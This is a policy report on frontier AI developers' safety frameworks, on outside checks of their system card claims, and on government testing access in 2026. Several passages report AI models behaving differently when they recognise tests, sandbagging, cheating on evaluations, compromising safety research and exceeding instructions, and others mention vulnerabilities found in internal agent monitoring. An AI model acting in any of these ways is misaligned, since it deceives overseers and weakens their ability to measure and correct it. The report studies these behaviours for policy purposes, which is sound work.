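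Many of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. Under SB 53, California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company that has promised only to consider a pause is unlikely to break that promise, so penalties may give lawyers a reason to make the next version vaguer. Before SB 53, though, a company that ignored even a clear promise would have faced little legal risk.

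Developers can also rewrite their promises. When Meta revised its framework, it changed the response to a "high" risk from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and said so in its list of changes. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without them. Neither California nor Illinois requires a company to get permission before changing its framework. In California, a company that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, and Illinois has a similar rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

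Developers sometimes cite the law as a reason for weakening a commitment. Microsoft used to commit to discussing improvements to its framework every six months. The 2026 version commits to doing so at least every twelve months, which is the legal minimum. Microsoft described the change as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations".

Publishing a framework would matter more if it also protected a company in court. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly proposed to shield developers from liability for critical harms they had not caused intentionally or recklessly, if they had published a safety protocol and met other conditions.

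### How fully developers announce changes

In a September 2026 study, Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, examined how much readers could learn about changes to a framework from the company's own account of them. Zhu collected every available public version of twelve developers' frameworks. Seven of the companies had published at least two labelled versions, and Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions.

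Zhu counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, trigger, responsible party, strength, disclosure or consequence. Zhu then checked the company's changelog, marked-up copy or announcement. Zhu classed a change as announced if a reader of these documents would learn what kind of commitment had changed and in which direction. A change was partly announced if the documents identified the commitment or its type but not the direction or substance, and silent if they did not identify the change.

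Eight of the twelve revisions came with an account, and those eight contained 392 material changes. Of these, 118 were silent and 134 partly announced:

Strict rate = (118 + 134) ÷ 392 = 64%

Lenient rate = 118 ÷ 392 = 30%

| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
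| OpenAI beta to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, four revisions | 43 | 23 | 22 | No account | No account |

Even a long explanation of a revision can leave out changes. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 used more than 14,000 words and explained why the company had loosened its commitments to pause, but did not mention that it had also dropped a promise to keep a list of further abilities that might need stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions, but its threshold for automated AI research no longer included the example of doubling the rate of progress. OpenAI's list of twelve changes did not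 mention that the company had weakened a commitment to enable external research and government access.

Zhu also found that 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. This figure excludes 173 commitments that companies added, a third of them in Meta's revision. Counting those additions as changes lowers the share to about 48%. The 75% figure is good evidence that companies loosened existing commitments, but it does not show that the frameworks became weaker overall.

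Companies announced 70% of weakenings only partly or not at all, compared with 52% of strengthenings. The difference almost disappears on the lenient standard, so companies seem to have described weakenings more vaguely rather than hidden them more often. Zhu does not infer intent. Changelog writers may simply be keener to describe what they worked to add.

AI models did much of the coding. Claude Fable 5.1 assisted with the first round, repeated it three times and later recoded disputed cases without seeing the earlier answers. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50. Zhu made the final decisions, but no second person independently coded any of the material. Revisions by Anthropic, which makes Claude, accounted for 165 of the 392 changes, so including another company's model would have been useful.

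The coders agreed well on whether a commitment had changed materially, but their agreement on whether a company had fully or partly announced the change fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Rechecking lowered the strict rate only from 67% to 64%, but the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%. Counting whole sections of a framework instead of single commitments gives 49% and 20%. The exact percentages are uncertain, but they all suggest that an official who reads only a company's summary will miss a good deal.

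SB 53 requires a company to justify changes to its framework, and the EU Code requires a changelog describing how and why the framework has changed. A company can satisfy either requirement with a general statement. Zhu proposes that companies list every material change and its direction, or publish a marked-up copy, as Anthropic has done for five of its revisions. The EU AI Office receives each version unredacted and can compare them, but the public may not be able to, since Anthropic has removed three earlier versions of its compliance framework from the site that hosted them.

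### Should developers set the thresholds?

Supporters of leaving thresholds to developers argue that nobody yet knows the right ones. The EU Code acknowledges that methods for understanding and ensuring safety are still evolving, and credits companies that find better ways to reach the same level of it. Tests written into a statute today might be useless in a year, because models had outgrown them or researchers had found better measures. Developers can update a framework in weeks. Letting them try different thresholds may also show which ones work. Stelling and colleagues accept that the low scores they gave may be natural in such a young field.

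Critics reply that a threshold combines a technical decision with a judgment about acceptable risk. Developers have real expertise in choosing which test best reveals whether a model could help someone make a weapon, but running the tests gives them no special authority to decide how much danger the public should accept in return for the model's benefits. Several companies also measure risk relative to their competitors, so the whole industry could lower its standards together. The frameworks could also be stronger even with present knowledge. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company adopting the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

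The reply is more convincing on acceptable risk than on tests. Governments can decide which harms matter and how much risk they will tolerate, then let developers propose tests and change them as the science improves. Governments can also develop alternatives to developers' measures. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, for example, has proposed combining triggers based on a model's abilities with separate safety benchmarks.

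California's SB 53 defines catastrophic harm but leaves each developer to decide which abilities make that harm too likely. By 1 January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The act does not require it to review the developers' thresholds.

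## How accurate the documents have proved when outsiders checked

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it claimed the model showed "a leap" in finding software flaws and in working out how to exploit them, both of which an attacker needs to do. Finding a flaw might mean noticing a line of code that could corrupt a computer's memory. Exploiting it means constructing the exact input that crashes the program or makes it run the attacker's commands. Outside evidence supports Anthropic's claim about exploiting flaws better than its claim about finding them.

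### Exploiting flaws

In April the UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete the whole attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It could not complete a second simulation, of an industrial control system.

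The institute reported "continued improvement" on the single challenges and a significant improvement on the long attacks. Its test networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the results support Anthropic's claim only for small, poorly defended networks.

In May the institute tested a newer version, which completed the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. Anthropic's partners had this newer version, so the April results that British ministers cited understated what the model in use could do.

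In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploitation, into one index and fitted a trend line to models' scores since early 2025. The trend would not have reached Mythos's April score until about November, which put Mythos about seven months ahead (90% interval 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Commentators who had called the two models equal were comparing GPT-5.5 with an earlier version of Mythos, or using tests on which both scored close to the maximum.

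Epoch AI's review relied partly on the companies themselves. It took many scores from their system cards and announcements, and one of the four benchmarks that contributed most to Mythos's lead was Anthropic's own. But another of the four was the UK institute's simulations, which also showed a large improvement, so Anthropic was right about this skill.

### Finding flaws

The claim about finding flaws is harder to judge because Anthropic gave its partners a new model along with up to $100 million in credits to run it. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws recorded for 21 notable organisations and found that the total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. The rise could be due to either a better model or a much larger budget for searching with models that were already good at finding flaws.

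Evidence from curl, a widely used program for transferring data, favours the second explanation. Its code is among the most heavily audited in the world, and its maintainers had reportedly already run several AI scanners on it. Mythos found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. But this result is weak evidence of how Mythos would perform on neglected software, where more flaws probably remain.

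XBOW, a security company with access to Mythos, found a clearer improvement. In its tests, Mythos missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6. XBOW put the odds of finding a flaw at about 11 to 1 for Mythos and 7.5 to 1 for GPT-5.5. The gap looks smaller when expressed as success rates, about 92% and 88%. According to The Decoder, XBOW also found that giving GPT-5.5 more time often produced equal or better results for less money.

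Epoch AI concluded that Mythos's advantage in finding flaws probably comes mostly from raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious, both of which save people time. But on present evidence, Anthropic probably overstated how much better Mythos was than earlier models at finding flaws on the same budget.

### How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research substantially but had not yet doubled its pace. The company's safety framework sets a threshold at a doubling. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic reaches that threshold if it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if AI's part in the research is a plausible cause. Cotra works at METR but did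 not work on its assessment of Anthropic.

METR also read the private version of the risk report, in which Anthropic was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but considered it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

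Anthropic therefore understated the acceleration. Its public sentence matched its central estimate, and the numerical gap was small, but the sentence omitted the company's doubt about which side of the threshold it was on. An official would have wanted to know about that doubt. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share offering that it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

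*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's own estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR made it. Over eleven weeks, METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews at Anthropic and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They did not try the unreleased models. Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

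| Basis of METR's estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's benchmark index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same index, other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index including other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement, including unpublished evidence | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR thought most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well, so the wider range in the second row better shows what the benchmarks can establish. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers and may not apply to more complex work.

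An outsider who looked only at released models would have seen less acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that an earlier Anthropic system card implied a speed-up of about 1.7, and that adding recent unreleased models raised the estimate to about 1.9. In informal polls, Anthropic employees gave a much higher figure, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated these answers as very loose evidence, since an experiment that takes less time to write may still have to wait for a training run.

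METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below half. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not explain the change. Tadepalli's argument concerns the computing power used for research. If AI helps researchers try more ideas, the company has good reason to buy more hardware to test them, and the hardware then deserves part of the credit. One version of the argument uses this formula:

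software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

If both inputs grow in proportion, labour accounts for 55% of the growth in progress. Applying that share to METR's 80% would leave about 44% for AI. This would weaken the case that AI was the main cause, but would not change the estimate that progress had roughly doubled.

### What Anthropic redacted, and why

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic told METR it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence it had seen, but it said readers had to rely on its judgement more than would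 be ideal.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety framework, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Brinsa reports that he defended them because the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

This reason is credible because competitors could learn a lot from knowing which research methods were working, and faster competitors would add to the danger that METR was measuring. But the right to redact would also let a company remove evidence because it was embarrassing, and the public could not tell which reason applied. METR reduced this problem by stating that it had described every redaction important to its conclusions.

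Redactions mattered much less in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

### METR's other reviews of Anthropic

Besides estimating the speed of research, METR has reviewed four of Anthropic's risk arguments from 2026. Two were about misaligned behaviour, including sabotage, and two were about automated research.

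| Anthropic's argument | METR on the conclusion | METR on the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| February: sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Agreed that risk was low | Mostly presented clearly; needed more analysis in places |
| February: automated research | Agreed that risk was very low | Inadequate to establish the conclusion |
| August: misalignment | Agreed that risk was low | Questioned the method |
| August: automated research | Agreed that risk was low | Public wording understated the acceleration |

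The February argument about automated research had the widest gap between conclusion and evidence. Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and how Anthropic framed the questions. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It agreed only because evidence had accumulated since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research.

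An official who relied on Anthropic's verdict would have been right, but too confident in the argument for it. This matters because the same weak survey might support a false conclusion about the next model. METR expected Anthropic to correct the public version, and published a second review to cover the changes.

Anthropic discovered another problem itself. In its August report, it disclosed that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the gap lasted eleven months and led the company to downgrade its February verdict. The February report had therefore overstated how well the safeguards were working. METR's review of that report dealt with automated research, so it would not have caught the error.

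In the same August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). This change is weaker evidence of an earlier mistake, because the risk may have grown with newer models. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* found the August report moderately reassuring, provided that Anthropic had not left out worse facts without saying so, because the company had volunteered so many unflattering ones.

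### Other system cards

Simula compared the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Its researchers assessed the reporting but did not test the models. They concluded that Anthropic had overstated how far outsiders could verify its results and understated how serious several declines in safety were.

One of these was the sevenfold increase that the UK institute found in the model's likelihood of compromising safety research. Mythos 5 was also worse at resisting malicious instructions hidden in its input and at handling conversations about self-harm. Anthropic reported these declines, so the complaint is about how much emphasis it gave them. A rare behaviour can still be rare after a sevenfold increase, so readers need the underlying rate to judge whether Anthropic's summary was too reassuring.

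Simula also criticised Anthropic for adding a safeguard that reduces the model's performance on some advanced tasks without telling users. The company had stopped disclosing some details about "contamination", which occurs when a model has seen test questions during training and may score too well on them. Even so, Simula judged that Anthropic provided more information about contamination, and more comparisons with competitors' models, than OpenAI or Google did. It found similar declines in safety in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

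METR has checked some of OpenAI's results more directly. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, METR examined whether the model was deliberately doing badly on tests, which would have made it look less capable than it was. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says that an AI system's review of GPT-5's reasoning helped establish that this was unlikely. The review also found many cases of the model cheating, which can raise scores. OpenAI also completed a checklist about the model, and its answers increased METR's confidence in the scores. The check supported OpenAI's results, although METR had to trust some of what the company told it.

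METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, later spent three weeks examining how OpenAI monitored its internal AI agents up to 21 July 2026 and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected production systems, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny. The exercise tested a safeguard rather than a particular claim in a system card, so it does not show that OpenAI had misdescribed its monitoring.

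### How accurate results can still mislead

Readers can draw the wrong conclusion from a system card even when every number in it is correct. Several of the strongest results in the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card depend on Anthropic's internal testing software, private methods, very large computing budgets or settings unavailable in the public version of the model. An outsider who runs the same benchmark and gets a lower score cannot tell whether Anthropic made a mistake or had a better setup. Simula found the same practices across the industry.

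Readers also need to know who ran an evaluation and how. In 2025 Leon Staufer and colleagues proposed that evaluators publish an "audit card" with their findings. The card would state who the evaluators were, what they set out to test, their methods, access and resources, how they protected the process from interference, and who reviewed the work. Most of the existing evaluation reports the researchers examined left out important context, such as conflicts of interest and the evaluators' level of access to the model.

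Such details can change how much weight a finding deserves. The misalignment review by Jurkovic and colleagues, for instance, relied solely on Anthropic's internal risk report, and they called it "relatively lightweight". METR (2026) disclosed that it had drafted the summary of its findings for the September system card, but that Anthropic could edit the text before METR approved it. In its November assessment, METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. None of these facts refutes a finding, but an official who reads only that METR agreed would not know about them.

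A third difficulty is that models sometimes recognise a test and behave differently. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its August report and warns that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. METR had already raised a similar concern about the alignment tests of Opus 4.6, according to PulseAugur, an automated news digest. In a 2025 study, Apollo Research and OpenAI found evidence that models were less likely to break rules covertly when they reasoned that someone was testing them.

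A hypothetical example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the cases it believes are real, but in only 0.1% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 90% of tests, a developer will measure this rate of misbehaviour:

0.90 × 0.1% + 0.10 × 5% = 0.59%

The rate in ordinary use would be more than eight times as high. More tests of the same kind would only measure the 0.59% more precisely. The developer would need tests that the model could not distinguish from real work, or evidence from real use.

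### Which documents get checked

Most of the checks described here concern Anthropic, largely because it publishes more and gave METR unusual access. A simple count of known errors would make Anthropic look less reliable than a company that published little and gave outsiders no access. Readers can also infer little from the results about companies such as xAI and Meta, whose documents outsiders have checked less in this way.

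Outsiders have also checked some subjects more than others, concentrating on hacking and automated research, where benchmarks give them something to measure. None of the checks described here repeated Anthropic's tests of whether its models could help with biological weapons, although those tests informed one of the company's most important safety judgements.

This selection could bias the results in either direction. A company may invite reviewers to look at its strongest arguments, which would make its documents seem more accurate than they are. Critics are more likely to pick a claim that already looks doubtful, as the sceptics of Mythos did, which would have the opposite effect.

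Some checks also never produce a result. Midway through METR's work in autumn 2026, Anthropic dropped a planned examination of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not reached a conclusion, so outsiders cannot tell whether the result would have been favourable. METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. In its review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, METR also warned that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the review.

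## Whether self-reporting displaces independent testing

Self-reporting would displace independent testing if it left governments with less independent assessment of AI models than they would have had without it. A treasury might refuse to pay for tests that a company has already run. A company might offer its system card in place of access to the model. Outside experts might also spend their limited time reviewing a 200-page document instead of testing the model.

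Nobody can observe what governments would have done without the documents, so counts of evaluations are hard to interpret. If outsiders go from 10 evaluations one year to 20 the next, while developers go from 10 to 90, the outsiders' share falls from 50% to 18% even though they are doing twice as much testing. But self-reporting could still have displaced some independent testing if outsiders would have run 30 evaluations without system cards.

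The available signs of displacement are whether outside testers can get new models, how much staff and money they have, and whose results officials cite. These are imperfect, because a rise in models' abilities could lead developers to write more and governments to test more without either causing the other. Comparing governments helps a little. In April 2026, officials in London, Berlin and Brussels could all read the same system card for Claude Mythos Preview, but only the British government is known to have tested the model.

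### How European agencies got access to Mythos

That month Politico asked officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe about their contact with Anthropic. Only Germany's BSI confirmed that it was discussing Mythos with the company. The BSI had learned something about how the model worked but could not test it, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, declined to say whether it was in contact with Anthropic. Laura Caroli, a researcher who helped draft the AI Act, told Politico that Anthropic had sidelined the EU by not putting the model on the market, where binding obligations would have applied.

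On 6 May the director of the EU AI Office, Lucilla Sioli, told a committee of the European Parliament: "In our analysis of the model, we have seen it presents significant capabilities." LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reported that her office had held talks with Anthropic but still had no access to the model, Mythos. Her staff had therefore analysed what other people had written about it. They presumably used Anthropic's system card, and may also have used the UK AI Security Institute's results, which had come out three weeks earlier. A legislator who heard "our analysis of the model" could easily have thought that the office had tested it.

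This is the closest the European case comes to self-reporting displacing independent testing, since an official presented a reading of documents as an analysis of the model. But the Commission did not treat that reading as sufficient. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said it would make sure to get access if necessary once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August. At the same hearing, Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, played down the urgency, saying companies were already using less sophisticated models to find and patch their own flaws.

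Pressure on Anthropic grew in May. The company declined to meet members of the European Parliament, saying the invitation had come at short notice. Thirty members from six political groups then asked the Commission to get ENISA access. OpenAI offered the Commission access to its latest model. George Osborne, a former British chancellor who leads OpenAI's talks with governments, said the company wanted to help Europe defend its institutions and utilities. The offer also made OpenAI look more cooperative than Anthropic.

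At the end of May, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, its early-access programme. ENISA would be the first EU body to get the Mythos model, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The two sides still had to agree on how ENISA would use the model securely. An ENISA source told Pisonero Hernández that access was not yet confirmed (*Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*).

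Two actions by the US government may have lengthened the wait. The 12 June export order applied to cyber defenders in partner countries as well as ordinary foreign users, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). In July CNBC reported that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed the government's approval for new access partners. The White House called the arrangement voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.

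On 10 September a Commission spokesperson confirmed that ENISA was testing both Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. ENISA had waited five months after Anthropic first announced Mythos, but only about a week after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI may have been more willing to allow testing. The Commission's enforcement powers had also begun on 2 August, so OpenAI was negotiating with a stronger regulator than Anthropic had faced in April. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* notes that the Commission has not said whether pressure led Anthropic to agree.

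Anthropic's warnings led European officials to demand a test, which is evidence that self-reporting can encourage independent testing. However, the warnings did not give the officials a way to get one quickly.

### Staff in Brussels and London

The AI Office had more than 125 staff in April, according to The Decoder, while The Next Web reported that it began enforcement in August with a team of 36. Both figures can be right, because the office does much besides enforcing the rules on advanced models. Neither is a count of the people who could test a model for dangerous abilities. Officials there reportedly thought in April that the office was understaffed and lacked the authority to respond to a major crisis.

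The UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £100 million in public funding. It had grown quickly from the technical team of just over 30 researchers recorded in its *Fourth progress report* in spring 2024. The Decoder attributes much of the difference between the institute and the AI Office to recruitment. The institute can pay more than standard civil service rates and has hired researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The AI Office has rigid pay scales, and its hiring takes so long that candidates accept other jobs.

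Self-reporting could have contributed to the AI Office's weakness, because a regulator that expects to work from developers' submissions may hire people to read them before it hires people to run tests. But the obstacles observers describe are mostly pay and bureaucracy, which would have slowed hiring whatever developers published. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, argues that the office should be able to test hacking abilities itself rather than rely on developers' attestations. It points out that ENISA spent weeks asking a private American company for a place in its programme.

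### Britain's early access, and the gap in September

The UK institute's access also depends on goodwill, because the institute has no legal power to make companies share models (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). Leading developers have still let it test many models before release, sometimes in considerable depth. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute's hacking tests of Mythos 5 used a version without the safeguards Anthropic applies to its public models.

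Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. About a week later, the Financial Times reported that the company had declined to submit it to the institute for testing before release, although similar American organisations had access. This was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

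Other evidence supports the report that Britain did not have access to the model. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this, and Anthropic's announcement limited the model to "a set of U.S. organizations" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). It is less clear whether Anthropic made the choice freely. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. A senior official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. If the policy already applied on 1 September, headlines saying that Anthropic "skipped" the British tests overstated the company's responsibility.

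The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold models from British testers because it wanted to secure American systems before developers shared the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) reports that the request also affected Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on 22 September. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days of interruption from Politico's story, but the interruption had already begun by 1 September for Mythos 5.1.

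| Model | UK AI Security Institute | ENISA |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | Tested it and published results on 13 April | No access in April |
| Claude Mythos 5 (June) | Tested it without Anthropic's cyber safeguards | Was testing it by 10 September |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September) | No access before release | No access in early September |

In September British officials could read Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 but had no pre-release test of their own to compare with it, because the US government wanted to test first. No official in either country argued that the system card made a British test unnecessary.

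The episode still raised fears in Britain that only Washington would review the most advanced models, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, wrote that any UK AI strategy relying on the country's testing institute beyond the next two years "is unserious", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. McBride expects Washington to increasingly treat its lead in AI as a security asset.

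### Whose results officials cite

British ministers have often cited the institute rather than system cards, as they did in their April letter to business leaders, which suggests that system cards have not displaced public testing. When the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, updated Parliament on 7 September, he cited the institute's finding that the length of hacking tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. But when he discussed cases in which AI agents had exceeded their instructions, he relied on reports by OpenAI and Anthropic as well as one by the institute (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*).

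The prime minister, Andy Burnham, used a similar mixture of sources on 30 November. He told a parliamentary committee that the institute had written to him the day before, and read out its conclusion that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The institute called this view highly uncertain. It also told him that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). As evidence of the rise in attacks, Burnham cited the National Cyber Security Centre, which had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

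Yet Burnham said his intervention also came from conversations with the leading developers, including Anthropic. He said that even people in the companies had become worried about the pace (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Part of the institute's letter was about AI companies using AI to build their next models, and most evidence about that has to come from inside the companies.

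The British statements, compared with Sioli's remark in May, suggest that officials prefer a public body's results but rely on developers' accounts when those results aren't available. A few statements by British ministers are weak evidence for a general rule, though, and ministers have political reasons to praise an institute that their government funds.

### Growth in outside testing

Government testing has expanded since developers began publishing detailed safety documents. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar institutes in ten other countries, including France and Japan, many of which had British help. France launched its institute, INESIA, in early 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute says it agreed in May 2026 to share research findings and good evaluation practice with its Australian counterpart. Several national institutes and independent evaluators also use Inspect, the British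 institute's free testing software, so new evaluators don't have to write their own.

Private evaluators such as METR have also gained access to companies' internal data, and METR would have had much less to review without Anthropic's risk reports.

Axios connected the Trump administration's new interest in testing to Mythos. The public can learn little from the voluntary scheme that followed, because the White House shows its framework only to companies that might take part (Fortune, 2026). On 9 October, the president's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents with their models. This would increase self-reporting to the government, but it might or might not lead to more tests.

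Developers' documents did not cause all of this growth. Britain set up its institute in 2023, before most developers had published a safety framework, and many of the other institutes grew out of the international summits that began that year. Models also became much better at hacking, and several broke into real systems. Any of these developments could have persuaded governments to pay for tests.

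The better evidence that self-reporting encourages independent testing comes from cases where officials cited a published claim, or a gap in one, as their reason for wanting more. ENISA's supporters in the European Parliament campaigned for access after Anthropic's announcement. In Britain, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, complained to Burnham that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's evidence. He also asked whether developers would accept the government's AI safety principles, one of which is that independent experts should check how developers manage risk, possibly from inside the companies. The committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) had already listed the lack of independent verification among ten gaps in British policy.

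On balance, the events of 2026 fit the view that self-reporting encourages independent testing better than the view that it displaces it, at least for hacking. Outside testing grew, and its interruptions had causes other than self-reporting. There is much less evidence about biological weapons, where public bodies publish less and developers' own judgements are harder to check. Governments may be relying on system cards in that area without any public decision to do so.

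### How much testing developers and outsiders do

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (November 2025), Anka Reuel, Avijit Ghosh and colleagues compared the two groups directly, though on different dangers. They examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 183 evaluations that came out after release, and interviewed developers. The subjects included bias, harmful content, environmental impact and the treatment of workers who label data.

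Developers' reporting on these subjects was sparse and often superficial, and had declined over time on bias and environmental impact. Academics, non-profits and other outsiders covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more widely and more rigorously. But only developers can authoritatively report where their training data came from or what their computing infrastructure consumes. The developers interviewed said such disclosures were a low priority unless they helped to sell the product or satisfied a regulator.

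This pattern is hard to reconcile with crowding out, because outsiders were most active on several of the subjects that developers had neglected. Developers may also have neglected those subjects partly because outsiders were already covering them, and the study cannot show who influenced whom. Its results may not apply to catastrophic risks, because anyone can test a public model for bias, but testing whether a model helps with weapons requires scarce expertise and often a version without safeguards.

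### What public testers still need from developers

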